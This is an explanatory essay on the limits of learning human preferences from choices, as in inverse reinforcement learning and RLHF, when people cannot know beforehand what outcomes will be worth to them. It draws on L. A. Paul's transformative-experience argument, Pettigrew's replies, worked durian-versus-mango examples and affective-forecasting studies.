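# Limits of learning human preferences from choices when outcomes cannot be known in advance

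## How choices are turned into estimates of what people want

Preference learning means estimating what a person values from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. A film service does this when it uses someone's viewing history to guess what to show them next. Developers of language models do it when they ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model to give more answers like the ones people picked. They rely on people's choices because nobody has a formula for what makes a conversation helpful, or for what counts as good in most other tasks outside games and puzzles.

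Inferring what people value from their choices only makes sense if they have some idea of what the options are worth to them, which they usually do. Someone who has eaten mangoes for thirty years has a good idea of how much they like mangoes. If the same person is deciding whether to try durian for the first time, a pungent fruit that some people love and others hate, they have to guess. Becoming a parent is even harder to judge in advance. Philosophers call it a transformative experience because people can only learn what it is like by living through it, and it may also change what they care about. The standard methods will convert any of these choices into a number, but what the number measures depends on what the chooser knew.

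### Choices as evidence

The practice of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. An observer infers a revealed preference from what a person does, such as taking a mango when a durian is available at the same price. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, including through a star rating or a comparison of two answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of this approach, explains its appeal. If people act to satisfy their preferences, an observer can work out from their choices what they prefer and how strongly, and express that strength as a single number. Mathematical results support this step. The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem, which states that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.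 One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms require only that preferences be consistent, so a person can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about whether she would like durian.

AI researchers tend to say "reward" where economists say "utility". A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person, and most preference learning methods search for one.

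In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or from its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and looks for reward functions that would make it so. Too many functions meet this condition. For example, a function that gives every outcome a zero is consistent with anything a person might do, because no action is then better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb that favour functions under which the observed behaviour earns the most reward relative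 to the alternatives.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs someone who can perform the task. Few people can make a simulated robot do a backflip, but nearly everyone can recognise one, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method in which people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. The method is a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human ratings scores highly. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in its simulated world. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left it out of the data. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements,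 and the agent trained on the network's scores in place of a true reward. The raters took three to five seconds per pair on average, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

A rater who watches a two-second clip of a backflip has seen everything they need to judge it. People who rate language model responses often haven't, since they may have to compare two pieces of advice before anyone has acted on either. A judgement given before the outcome is known is called foresight feedback.

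Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a robot can learn what people want from almost any behaviour by treating it as a choice, provided it can work out what the alternatives were and what each would have meant for its own conduct. If someone hits the off switch, for example, the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop rather than carry on as planned, because they could have left the switch alone. Shoes in a neat row by the door are also evidence, because somebody made the effort to arrange them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has to guess the alternatives, and that a wrong guess leads to a wrong estimate of what the person values.

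### The Boltzmann choice model

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the data as a list of records, each containing two stretches of behaviour and a 1 or a 0 to show which one the person chose. To infer a reward function from this list, the designer must add an assumption about how people choose. The simplest is that they always take the better option and choose at random when indifferent. But people make mistakes, and under this assumption every mistake counts as a preference. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might well infer that the player wanted to lose.

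The usual repair is the Boltzmann choice model, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. Better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). For two options A and B, with values V(A) and V(B), the chance that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(β × V(A)) / [exp(β × V(A)) + exp(β × V(B))]

which, after dividing top and bottom by exp(β × V(A)), becomes

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B)))]

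The second form shows that only the gap between the two values matters. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher value. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking that option. If A's value is higher by 0.2, the person picks A about 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20.

An observer who knows how often the person picks A can invert the formula to get the gap, which is the logarithm of P(A) / (1 − P(A)), divided by β. Frequencies alone determine only the product of β and the gap, so a designer who assumes a β twice its true value will infer a gap half as large as the real one.

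Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model with this formula. They took the value of a clip to be the sum of the predicted rewards along it and left out β, so the scale of the rewards served the same purpose. They compare the result to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better, so the predicted chance of the better clip being chosen never rises above 95%.

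A designer who has less data, or some prior idea of what people want, can use Bayes' rule instead, as Jeon and colleagues do. The system starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that the function assigns to the person's choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Candidates under which the choice was unlikely become less probable.

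Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann form by deriving it as the least committal assumption (the distribution with the highest entropy) about an agent that settles for an option within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human error is not just random noise. People consistently misjudge small probabilities in the same direction, and they weigh losses more than gains. A person who has never tasted durian poses a similar difficulty, because they may choose very carefully but rely on a mistaken forecast of whether they will like it. Changing β makes the modeled choices more or less erratic, but it cannot represent this kind of mistake.

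### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Russell has proposed building all of AI on this kind of inference. He set out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are", which gives it a reason to keep watching people and to let them correct it. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". In *If We Succeed*, Russell defines behaviour very broadly, including inaction, requests, commands and even social structures as well as choices.

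An assistance game expresses the three principles mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward given by the human's reward function. The human knows this function, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over what it might be and updates that distribution as it watches her act. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. She might show it where the spare coffee is, which is a slow way to make one cup but a good way to get many later. In some versions of the game, the human does not know her own preferences, but the basic form is still used. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, starts with an objective that the human knows and the robot does not.

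### Expected value and experienced value

These methods all assume that people's choices track what is valuable to them. *What Happiness Research Can Tell Us About Self-Control Problems and Utility Misprediction* (Stutzer and Frey, 2006) explains that standard economics assumes people can predict how much utility a good will bring them, now and later, and can maximise it, so their behaviour reveals consistent preferences. IRL assumes that behaviour is close to optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a big limitation and gives the example of a film viewer who samples several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. In the assistance game, the assumption is part of the rules, because the human sees the reward function at the start.

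"Value to the chooser" can mean expected value or experienced value. Expected value is what the person thinks beforehand that an option will be worth to them on average. Experienced value is what the outcome turns out to be worth to the person who lives it. The two are nearly the same for someone choosing a mango after thirty years of eating them. A choice can reflect only expected value, because experienced value does not yet exist when the person chooses.

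The Boltzmann model can account for uncertainty about what will happen after a choice. In the version Jeon and colleagues give, an option with several possible results is valued at their mean reward. The reward of each result is fixed, so the model doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward itself. A diner who orders durian for the first time has this second kind of uncertainty, because she knows she will eat durian but not how rewarding it will be.

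Economists made a similar argument long before AI researchers did. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An observer who relied only on his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good, even after watching him choose many times.

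Such deep amnesia is rare, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with ordinary memories also make choices that fail to maximise what they later experience. They were responding to the view that economists could ignore experience because nobody can measure it and because rational people's choices already contain all the information about it. Their own measure, experienced utility, is narrower than experienced value as defined above because it counts only pleasure and pain. They restrict their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has established that pleasure and pain are what matter. A parent who is more tired and less cheerful than before, but who would not go back, may have lost experienced utility without losing experienced value.

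### Mango or durian

The two quantities can differ even in a simple choice, such as a diner's choice between mango and durian. She knows mango well, and it is worth 0.6 to her. She has never tasted durian, but from what friends have told her, she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will love it (a value of 1) and a 0.6 chance that she will find it worthless (a value of 0). Durian's expected value to her is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the value of mango. With β = 5, the Boltzmann formula gives the chance that she picks mango as 1 / [1 + exp(−5 × 0.2)], or about 73%.

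Suppose a hundred such diners each choose once, all with the same liking for mango and the same expectation about durian. About 73 of them take the mango. From that frequency, a system given β = 5 infers a gap of 0.2 in mango's favour. This estimate exactly matches what the diners expect, but it is wrong about how the two fruits would taste to any of them, whichever way the durian turns out.

| | Mango | Durian | Gap | Chance of picking mango at β = 5 |
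|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the diner expects | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 for mango | 73% |
| If she turns out to love durian | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 for durian | 12%, had she known |
| If she turns out to dislike it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 for mango | 95%, had she known |

The gap of 0.2 is an average of the two real possibilities, weighted by the diner's own odds. No diner at the table has that true gap, and its direction is wrong for every diner who would have loved the durian. Observing a thousand first-timers would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. More careful diners would not help either. At β = 20, about 98% would choose mango, which would give the system clearer evidence of the same average.

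Bayes' rule produces a more worrying error when the system applies it to a single diner. Suppose the system starts with the same odds as she does, 40% that durian is worth 1 to her and 60% that it is worth 0, and assumes, as the basic models do, that she knows which. She orders mango. A diner who knew she loved durian would do that only 12% of the time, and one who knew she hated it would do it 95% of the time, so the system cuts its probability that she would love durian from 40% to about 8%. But she doesn't know how durian would taste to her, so her order gives no information about that, and the correct probability is still 40%.

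The number 0.2 is still the right one for predicting what such diners will order next time if none of them tastes durian before then. It would also be a reasonable basis for ordering on their behalf if nobody could ever learn more. Russell argues more generally that a machine unsure of its objective may replace the possible objectives with their average when no further evidence can come, but that this is invalid when further evidence is available, as it is here, because a diner can take a bite of durian.

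Suppose a second diner has eaten durian since childhood and values it at 0.4, a little less than mango at 0.6. At β = 5 he too picks mango 73% of the time, and the system infers the same gap of 0.2, this time correctly. The designer cannot tell from the two diners' orders that evening that his reflect a settled taste and hers a guess. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes the general point that a system can learn preferences only if it has built-in assumptions about how those preferences relate to what it observes. A designer who has an estimate of 0.2 but no record of who has tasted what has already made such an assumption, perhaps without noticing. The designer must know more before the estimate may guide what the system does.

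## Sorting the ways in which an outcome's value can be unknown

A designer who wants to learn preferences from people's choices has to know what each person didn't know when choosing. A diner may not know what a dish is worth to her because she can't read the menu, and a translation will help. If she can read the menu but has never tasted anything like the dish, she needs to try some. Someone deciding whether to have a first child can neither get a full description of what it will be like nor try it first.

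### Four kinds of ignorance

First, a person may not know an outcome's value because she lacks a fact about the option. Someone who applies to adopt a child may not know whether the agency will accept her, and a diner may not know that the curry contains peanuts. Both know their own tastes well enough that, once they learn the missing fact, they can predict fairly accurately what they would get from the option.

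The designer then sets aside the questions that facts could settle and asks whether the person could easily try the option and go back. A diner who knows durian's price, its sugar content and what her friends think of it may still not know whether she will like it, but she can find out by taking one bite.

People can't try some options before choosing them. L. A. Paul's *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) describes a man, blind from birth, who wants retinal surgery but can't try out sight first. Last, the designer asks whether the option will change what the person values, as a first child often does. If it will, even a perfect forecast of her reaction doesn't settle whether her present or future values should count, which is a separate problem from not knowing how she will react.

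| What the chooser doesn't know | Example | What would tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the option | A menu in a language she can't read | A translation |
| Her own taste, where she can sample | A first durian | A bite |
| Her own taste, where trying means committing | An operation to gain sight | Only the operation |
| What she will value afterwards | A first child | Only living through the change |

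One choice can involve all four. A prospective parent may not know what nurseries charge, but she can look it up. She can learn how to hold a baby or change a nappy by looking after a friend's baby. Paul argues that this won't teach her what it is like to have a child of her own, so some ignorance remains after she has looked up the facts and tried what she can. Being able to reverse a decision also doesn't make it a trial. An emigrant can move back home, but Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, points out that some experiences have lasting effects on a person even when she can undo the action.

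### Paul's argument about the first child

Paul's best-known argument concerns options that people cannot try before choosing. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) imagines someone who is healthy and solvent enough to have a child and who decides whether to have one by reflecting on what it would be like, as parenting guides recommend. Paul compares this with the rule of maximising expected value, which requires a value and a probability for each possible outcome, though she accepts rough values.

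1. The person wants to choose on the basis of what having a child would be like for her.
2. To choose rationally on that basis, she must be able to give what it would be like at least an approximate value.
3. Nobody can know what a radically new kind of experience is like before having it.
4. Having a first child is a radically new kind of experience.
5. Someone who cannot know what an experience is like cannot determine its value, even roughly, so there is no value that she could rationally assign to it.

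So she cannot rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless on the basis of what having a child would be like, since both choices require the same comparison. Paul does not claim that having children is irrational. People used to have them because they needed an heir or help on the farm, and a person with reasons like these can decide without considering the unknown experience.

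Paul supports the third premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or terrify her. Paul makes the same point about food by quoting the philosopher David Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, and said he would never know what it was like unless he did. In a footnote, she cites a similar example from the decision theorist Paul Weirich, who doubts that even a perfect mind could easily put a value on the taste of pineapple without having tried it.

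Paul supports the fourth premise by pointing to the intensity of carrying, giving birth to and first holding one's own child, and to the hormonal changes that both mothers and fathers undergo. She thinks it would be odd to accept that people learn something new from first tasting Vegemite but deny that they do from having their first child.

The fifth premise is the most disputed. Paul allows that a person might guess a value correctly, but says this would be luck, because the person had no evidence for the guess. She compares the prospective parent to someone who has to decide what a lottery ticket is worth without knowing the prize.

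Decision theorists have rules for people who lack probabilities, but Paul argues that these don't help when the values of the outcomes are unknown. Under "maximin", a person chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and under "maximax", the act whose best outcome is best. A cautious diner at an unpromising restaurant in the American Midwest can use maximin to choose steak over seafood, because she has eaten bad seafood and knows how unpleasant it is. A first-time visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite can't use either rule, since both require values for the outcomes. She could list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as the two possibilities, but Paul replies that she still wouldn't know how intense the delight or disgust would be.

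### Two kinds of transformation

People who taste Vegemite for the first time or have their first child learn something they could not have learned otherwise. Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a core preference or how someone defines the kind of person she is, which tasting Vegemite rarely does. In her précis, Paul reserves "transformative experience" in the strict sense for experiences that are both, where learning what something is like changes what the person cares about.

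Her example there is a one-time offer from Dracula to become a vampire. All of his followers you have talked to recommend it. A friend who accepted says that the idea of drinking blood disgusted him at first but that he is now very happy, and that you would have to become a vampire to understand why. You can't know what a vampire's life is like, so you are in the same position as Mary. The bite may also have changed what your friend wants, which makes his happiness hard to interpret.

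People can face a change in values even when they know what the outcomes would be like. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines knowing that if he adopts a child, he will come to value time with family more and time with friends less. He already knows what both are like. But he would rank the options one way before adopting and the other way afterwards, and no further information about the experience would resolve this conflict.

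Paul's argument that the expected value rule can't be applied requires only epistemic transformation, so it covers trying durian as well as becoming a parent. The problem hardly matters for durian. Paul says that when a new experience is trivial or easy to undo, people can skip it or try it just to see.

### Treating one's own utility as an unknown

Pettigrew replies that decision theory can already handle this. People deal with uncertainty about the world by listing the ways it might be and giving each a probability, and he proposes that they do the same with their own utilities. How much a person would value being a parent is another fact she doesn't know, so she can list the possible answers and give each a probability, which philosophers call a credence.

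Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose that parents fall into three groups. For 10% of them, being a parent is worth more than anything else in their lives, and they give it a utility of 10. Another 60% are glad of it but don't rank it above love, close friendship or a successful career, and give it 3. The remaining 30% would rather not have had the experience, and give it −12. Someone who thinks these figures are a good guide to her own case, and who is certain that an adoption agency would accept her, can work out the expected utility of applying:

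0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8

If life without a child is worth 0 to her, she should not apply. Although 70% of the parents are glad to be parents, the losses of the others outweigh their gains. She has used the rule that Paul said she couldn't use, and she did so without finding out what parenthood is like. The diner who gave herself a 0.4 chance of loving durian did the same.

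Pettigrew's method also avoids the problem that "delicious" and "disgusting" leave the intensity open, because a utility of 10 specifies it. All possible utilities are real numbers, so a person can list them without having had any of the experiences they might belong to. She does need some idea of what a 10 amounts to, and the comparisons with love and friendship can give her one if she has experienced them.

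Pettigrew reports that Paul, in reply, accepts that a person can divide up the possibilities in this way and form credences about them, but objects to where the credences come from. When someone chooses between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, she imagines eating each one and consults her own reaction. A prospective parent who relies on figures about other people leaves her own point of view out of the decision, which Paul thinks makes the choice inauthentic. Paul warns of a future decided by "Big Data or Big Morality". In her paper on parenthood, she imagines Anne, who has always expected that a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because the statistics favour it. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre.

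Pettigrew responds that Anne would not be deferring to the majority if she used the figures properly. Suppose he reads a survey in which 70% of a large random sample from his own population put a high value on being a parent. He might then have a credence of 70% that he would too. If he later learned that the respondents disagreed with him drastically about everything else, he would discard that figure. Someone who only wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to discard it, but Pettigrew consults other people's utilities because they are evidence about his own.

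This seems right, and Paul's complaint about authenticity is in any case weaker than the claim that no value is rationally available. Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that Paul accepts that a person can sometimes choose rationally by relying on what others say, though the choice is then inauthentic. She makes an exception when the evidence is overwhelming. Someone who has never taken heroin, for example, can refuse it both rationally and authentically because there is clear scientific evidence of how badly taking it tends to turn out. Authenticity may matter a great deal to the chooser, but an observer who wants to infer her preferences cares more about whether she had an expectation and acted on it.

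Another objection to Pettigrew's method, which he attributes to the philosopher Sarah Moss, is that a credence can justify an action only if it amounts to knowledge, and a figure taken from a broad population often doesn't. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but that is not a good estimate for a particular man of 35, since the rate among men of his age may be quite different. A prospective adopter faces the same problem with figures for all parents, because adoptive parents, or parents with as much family support as he has, may feel differently. If so, he may know only that the probability lies within a range.

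Pettigrew objects that this would apply equally to a doctor deciding whether to give a patient a treatment that she knows cured 98% of patients in a trial, so the problem is not special to new experiences. That is a fair criticism of Moss's argument as a defence of Paul, but people may still have only a range of probabilities, which would limit what anyone can learn from their choices.

### Knowing the value without knowing what it is like

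Other philosophers attack the fifth premise directly. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, by asking those who have had it, seeing how others behave towards it, or comparing it with experiences they know. Dougherty and colleagues say that such comparisons give partial knowledge of a new experience, which is often enough to assign credences about how desirable it would be.

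Paul had considered the appeal to resemblance. Knowing that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite doesn't help someone who has tasted neither, and she thinks nothing in a childless person's life is similar enough to having a child. This answer is convincing about Vegemite but less so about parenthood. Parenthood includes sleepless nights, love, worry and the loss of free time, which most adults have known in some form. How these combine is new to a first-time parent. But premise five says that someone who has never had a child can't estimate the value of having one even roughly, and a rough estimate doesn't require knowing exactly how they combine.

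Sharadin (2015) argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* that how an experience feels depends on what the person having it is like and on facts about the experience that people can find out beforehand. Someone who knows enough about both can form reasonable expectations about the feeling, even if she cannot imagine it.

Paul gives the example of a blind man who could gain sight. Someone could tell him that green will be his favourite colour, and he would still not know what seeing green is like. Paul grants that he would have learned something about its value to him, and says that expert advice can fill the gap in a person's knowledge of values. But she says it can't help him understand the life he would be choosing. She thinks this matters because the choice has drawbacks. He would probably find it harder to get around, and his relationships with his wife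 and children might change. Knowing what sight was like could help him understand why those drawbacks were worth bearing. That is a good reason to want the knowledge, but it doesn't show that he can't assign a value without it.

Villiger describes several critics who argue that people can decide most of these choices on other values, such as moral ones, without considering how the experience will feel, unless they care about little else. Paul replies that the unknown part may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. She accepts that this won't always happen. If the Australian tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could rationally accept for the money. She thinks the experience of having a child is much more likely to outweigh the rest. Villiger agrees that the unknown part could always outweigh everything else, but argues in *Rational transformative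 decision-making* that a person who wants the transformative outcome can control the risk by drawing on what she knows from earlier decisions.

### Choosing in order to discover

Paul proposes that a person facing such a choice can ask whether she wants to find out what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out well. Paul calls the worth of finding out "revelatory value." On this account, someone who rationally becomes a parent does so to discover who she will become, while someone who rationally declines does so because she prefers to keep her current life and remain who she is. Neither has to predict how happy she would be, and a person who remains childless has made no mistake even if she would have been happier with a child.

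Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted this solution, and gives three main criticisms. First, if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh a person's moral reasons, it should be able to outweigh her curiosity too, and Paul hasn't explained why it wouldn't. Second, it is unclear what kind of value revelation has. If its value lies in how the discovery feels, the person can't know it in advance either. If it lies in something else, such as having a wider range of experiences, the feel of the experience could outweigh it. Third, curiosity is little help in choosing between two transformative options, such as emigrating and having a child, because both would satisfy it.

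Paul touches on the last case in her reply to critics, where she says that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another. This describes the choice correctly but gives no method for making it, so the proposal is incomplete as a rule for rational decisions. It is still a plausible description of why people sometimes do new things, and that alone is a problem for anyone who infers values from choices.

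### What an observer can infer

An economist might reply that this debate is irrelevant to observers. Pettigrew points out that Paul's challenge applies only to theories on which people derive their preferences from their utilities. Many decision theorists do the reverse and derive utilities from preferences, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. On that view, a person doesn't have to know her utility for parenthood before she chooses, and Villiger notes that her decision counts as rational as long as her preferences obey the axioms.

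This saves the theory of revealed preference from Paul's argument, but makes the theory less useful to a designer. If the utility of parenthood is only a number that fits the person's preferences, it need not describe anything she believes about being a parent. Consistency is also harder to test in practice, because people choose to have a first child only once, whereas an observer can watch someone choose among fruit for a month.

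A choice therefore reveals different things depending on how the person made it. If she has credences about her own utilities and acts on them, as Pettigrew recommends, her choice reveals an expectation. An observer who saw the choices of many people with the beliefs in his adoption example could at best recover −0.8. Like the diners' gap of 0.2, that number is an average that no individual would experience.

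A diner's choice reveals less if she has only a range of probabilities. Suppose she can say only that her chance of loving durian is between 0.2 and 0.8. With the same values for the two fruits as before, durian's expected value is also between 0.2 and 0.8, while mango's is 0.6. Some decision theorists would permit her to order any fruit that has the highest expected value at some probability in her range, so she could order either. If she orders mango, the observer learns that her range includes probabilities of 0.6 or less. He can't infer the difference in expected value between the two fruits, because she has no single expected value for durian.

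Someone who chooses a dish to find out what it is like may have no expectation about its taste. Suppose 70 out of 100 diners order durian because they are curious. A system that uses the Boltzmann choice model with β = 5 will infer that durian is worth about 0.17 more to them than mango, and will predict that about 70% of them will order it again. But once they have tasted it, their curiosity is gone. If 40% love it and 60% find it worthless, as in the earlier example, only about 38% of those who tried it will choose it the next time.

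Other people follow a rule of thumb, such as never ordering anything they haven't eaten before. A hundred diners with this rule will all order mango. The Boltzmann formula then has no finite solution, because the inferred gap grows without limit as the share choosing mango approaches 100%. The system will conclude that they dislike durian as strongly as its settings allow, even though they have no opinion about its taste. Similarly, an observer might infer from a person's decision to remain childless that she expected parenthood to be worth little to her. But if she decided in the way Paul recommends, she made no such estimate and only preferred to keep the life she had.

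A designer could try to tell these diners apart by giving them new information. Someone acting on an expectation should become more willing to order durian after hearing that people who share her tastes love it, while someone following a strict rule against new food would not change her order. The designer can also give information to someone deciding whether to have a first child, but can't watch the same person make that choice again.

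### A philosopher's question about RLHF

Paul raised a related objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback in spring 2022, in a question to Brian Christian during a public talk at Yale about his book *The Alignment Problem*. Christian had described the backflip experiment by Christiano and colleagues. *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, by the forum user TW123, transcribed her question in November 2022.

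Paul said that the method worked because the raters already knew what a backflip was. She was more worried about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, the internet or a president who doesn't follow the rule of law. People are bad at predicting or describing such events before they happen, and the events may change so much that earlier judgements about which outcomes are better no longer hold. Christian agreed, and talked about models whose uncertainty is well calibrated. Paul answered that being unsure whether a thing is A, B or C is different from not yet being able to classify it at all, which was her concern.

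This goes further than her argument about parenthood. Pettigrew's method can handle an experience that nobody involved has had, as long as they can name it and so list how much they might value it, but it can't assign a probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of. Villiger notes that decision theorists have long studied this problem as awareness growth, an expansion of the set of outcomes a person considers possible. The four-way sorting above also assumes that the designer and the chooser can say what the option is. Raters can't compare two responses to an event that no one has imagined, and a designer has no straightforward way to tell which of the raters' existing judgements such an event would overturn.

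In the post, TW123 doesn't claim that the objection is original, and had the impression that Paul hadn't yet spent much time on AI safety. Commenters disagreed about whether it was an objection to RLHF in particular. One said that developers could use RLHF to train a model to ask questions whenever it was confused about someone's preferences. Someone replied that the model would also have to know when to be confused, and that developers might teach it this by exposing it to many extreme and unexpected events, but knew of nobody doing such research at the time.

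A different commenter distinguished two cases that bear on the last row of the sorting table. In the first, the right answer is obvious to people, but the AI system hasn't learned it. In the second, several futures are compatible with what people have valued so far, and choosing one helps determine what they will value. If a model treated every question as already having an answer, the commenter expected it to do well in the first case but to settle the second in ways people wouldn't approve of.

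Asking questions helps the model when the person knows the answer, as with a backflip. But a diner who has never eaten durian can only reply with the guess she would have used to order.

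## Checking how well people predict what they will like

Researchers can check these predictions by asking people how much they expect to like something, then asking how much they like it once they have had it. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. They usually measure liking, happiness or satisfaction with life, which don't cover all of experienced value.

Some errors would hardly matter to a system that learns from choices. If people expected every outcome to affect them twice as strongly as it does, they would still rank the outcomes correctly, and the Boltzmann choice model would only make the gaps between them twice too large. Errors that differ between options matter more because they can change the ranking. In an invented example, someone expects a bigger house to be worth 0.8 to her and a home near her friends 0.6, so she buys the bigger house.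 If the house gives her half of what she expected, she gets 0.4. If living near her friends would have given her nine-tenths of what she expected, she would have got 0.54. The University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019), a press release about a study of major life events, describes the same problem. People adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances, so they are especially likely to choose wrongly when they trade one for the other.

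### Changing tastes

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, tested whether people can predict how their liking for something will change as they have more of it. Volunteers ate the same ice cream while listening to the same piece of music on eight consecutive working days, and rated both each time. After the first session they predicted their later ratings. In a variant, they ate plain low-fat yoghurt. Liking rose in some cases and fell in others, but the changes people predicted had almost no correlation with the actual changes.

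The volunteers had already tasted the food when they made these predictions. A diner who takes one bite of durian learns whether she likes it today, but may have little idea whether she would like it after eating it daily for a week.

Decades of experience with other products don't seem to help much either. In *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006), 20 undergraduates and 20 of their parents tried two foods and two body products, all fairly unfamiliar, for eight days. Both generations predicted poorly how their liking would change, although the parents had had decades longer to notice how their own tastes change. A sample of 40 is too small to rule out a modest advantage for the parents, but the result counts against the idea that people get better at this simply by getting older.

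People's current state also affects what they choose for later. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), participants chose between fruit and junk food to be received a week later, and how hungry they were when choosing affected what they picked. A designer who asks people just before lunch what they want to eat next Tuesday may therefore get different answers from one who asks just after lunch.

### Break-ups and tenure decisions

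People are much better at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad than how strong the feeling will be or how long it will last. *Affective forecasting* (2022), the Happier Lives Institute's review of this research, describes the first kind of prediction as very accurate and finds most of the errors in the other two.

The best-known evidence for these errors comes from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). The researchers asked 571 psychology students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, and analysed the 532 complete answers. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one. The 334 who were single predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness reported by other students who had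 been through the event.

In a second study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be at various times up to ten years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. Another 67 people, whose tenure cases the university had already decided, reported how happy they were.

| Event | Average forecast | Average report from people who had lived it |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 (six months or less), 5.71 (longer) |
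| Break-up | 3.89 | 5.42 (within the past two months), 5.46 (earlier) |
| Winning tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Losing tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |

The students accurately predicted how happy people would be in new relationships, but they expected break-ups to leave people much less happy than they did. The professors expected winners and losers to differ by about 2.5 points over the first five years. Among people who had lived through the decision, the difference was about 0.5 points, and the sample was too small to tell whether it was more than chance.

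Both studies compared forecasts with reports from different people, so differences between the two could have other explanations. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a student who imagines a break-up may picture her partner leaving her, while many of the students who had been through a break-up may have initiated it. The second study avoids this problem because hardly anyone wants to be denied tenure, but only seven of the professors who replied had been denied it in the previous five years.

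Smith and colleagues (2008), whose work the Happier Lives Institute describes, followed the same kidney patients over time and still found that they overestimated the benefit of a transplant. The patients expected it to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. A year after the operation, they put the improvement at 15 points.

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons why people overestimate how long their feelings will last. One is focalism, the tendency to think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on at the time. Another, which they call immune neglect, is that people are good at making the best of bad events but don't notice themselves doing it, so they leave it out of their forecasts. For example, someone may decide after a break-up that her partner was never right for her. Since people have less need to explain away good events,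 immune neglect could explain why the students accurately predicted how they would feel after starting a relationship but not after a break-up.

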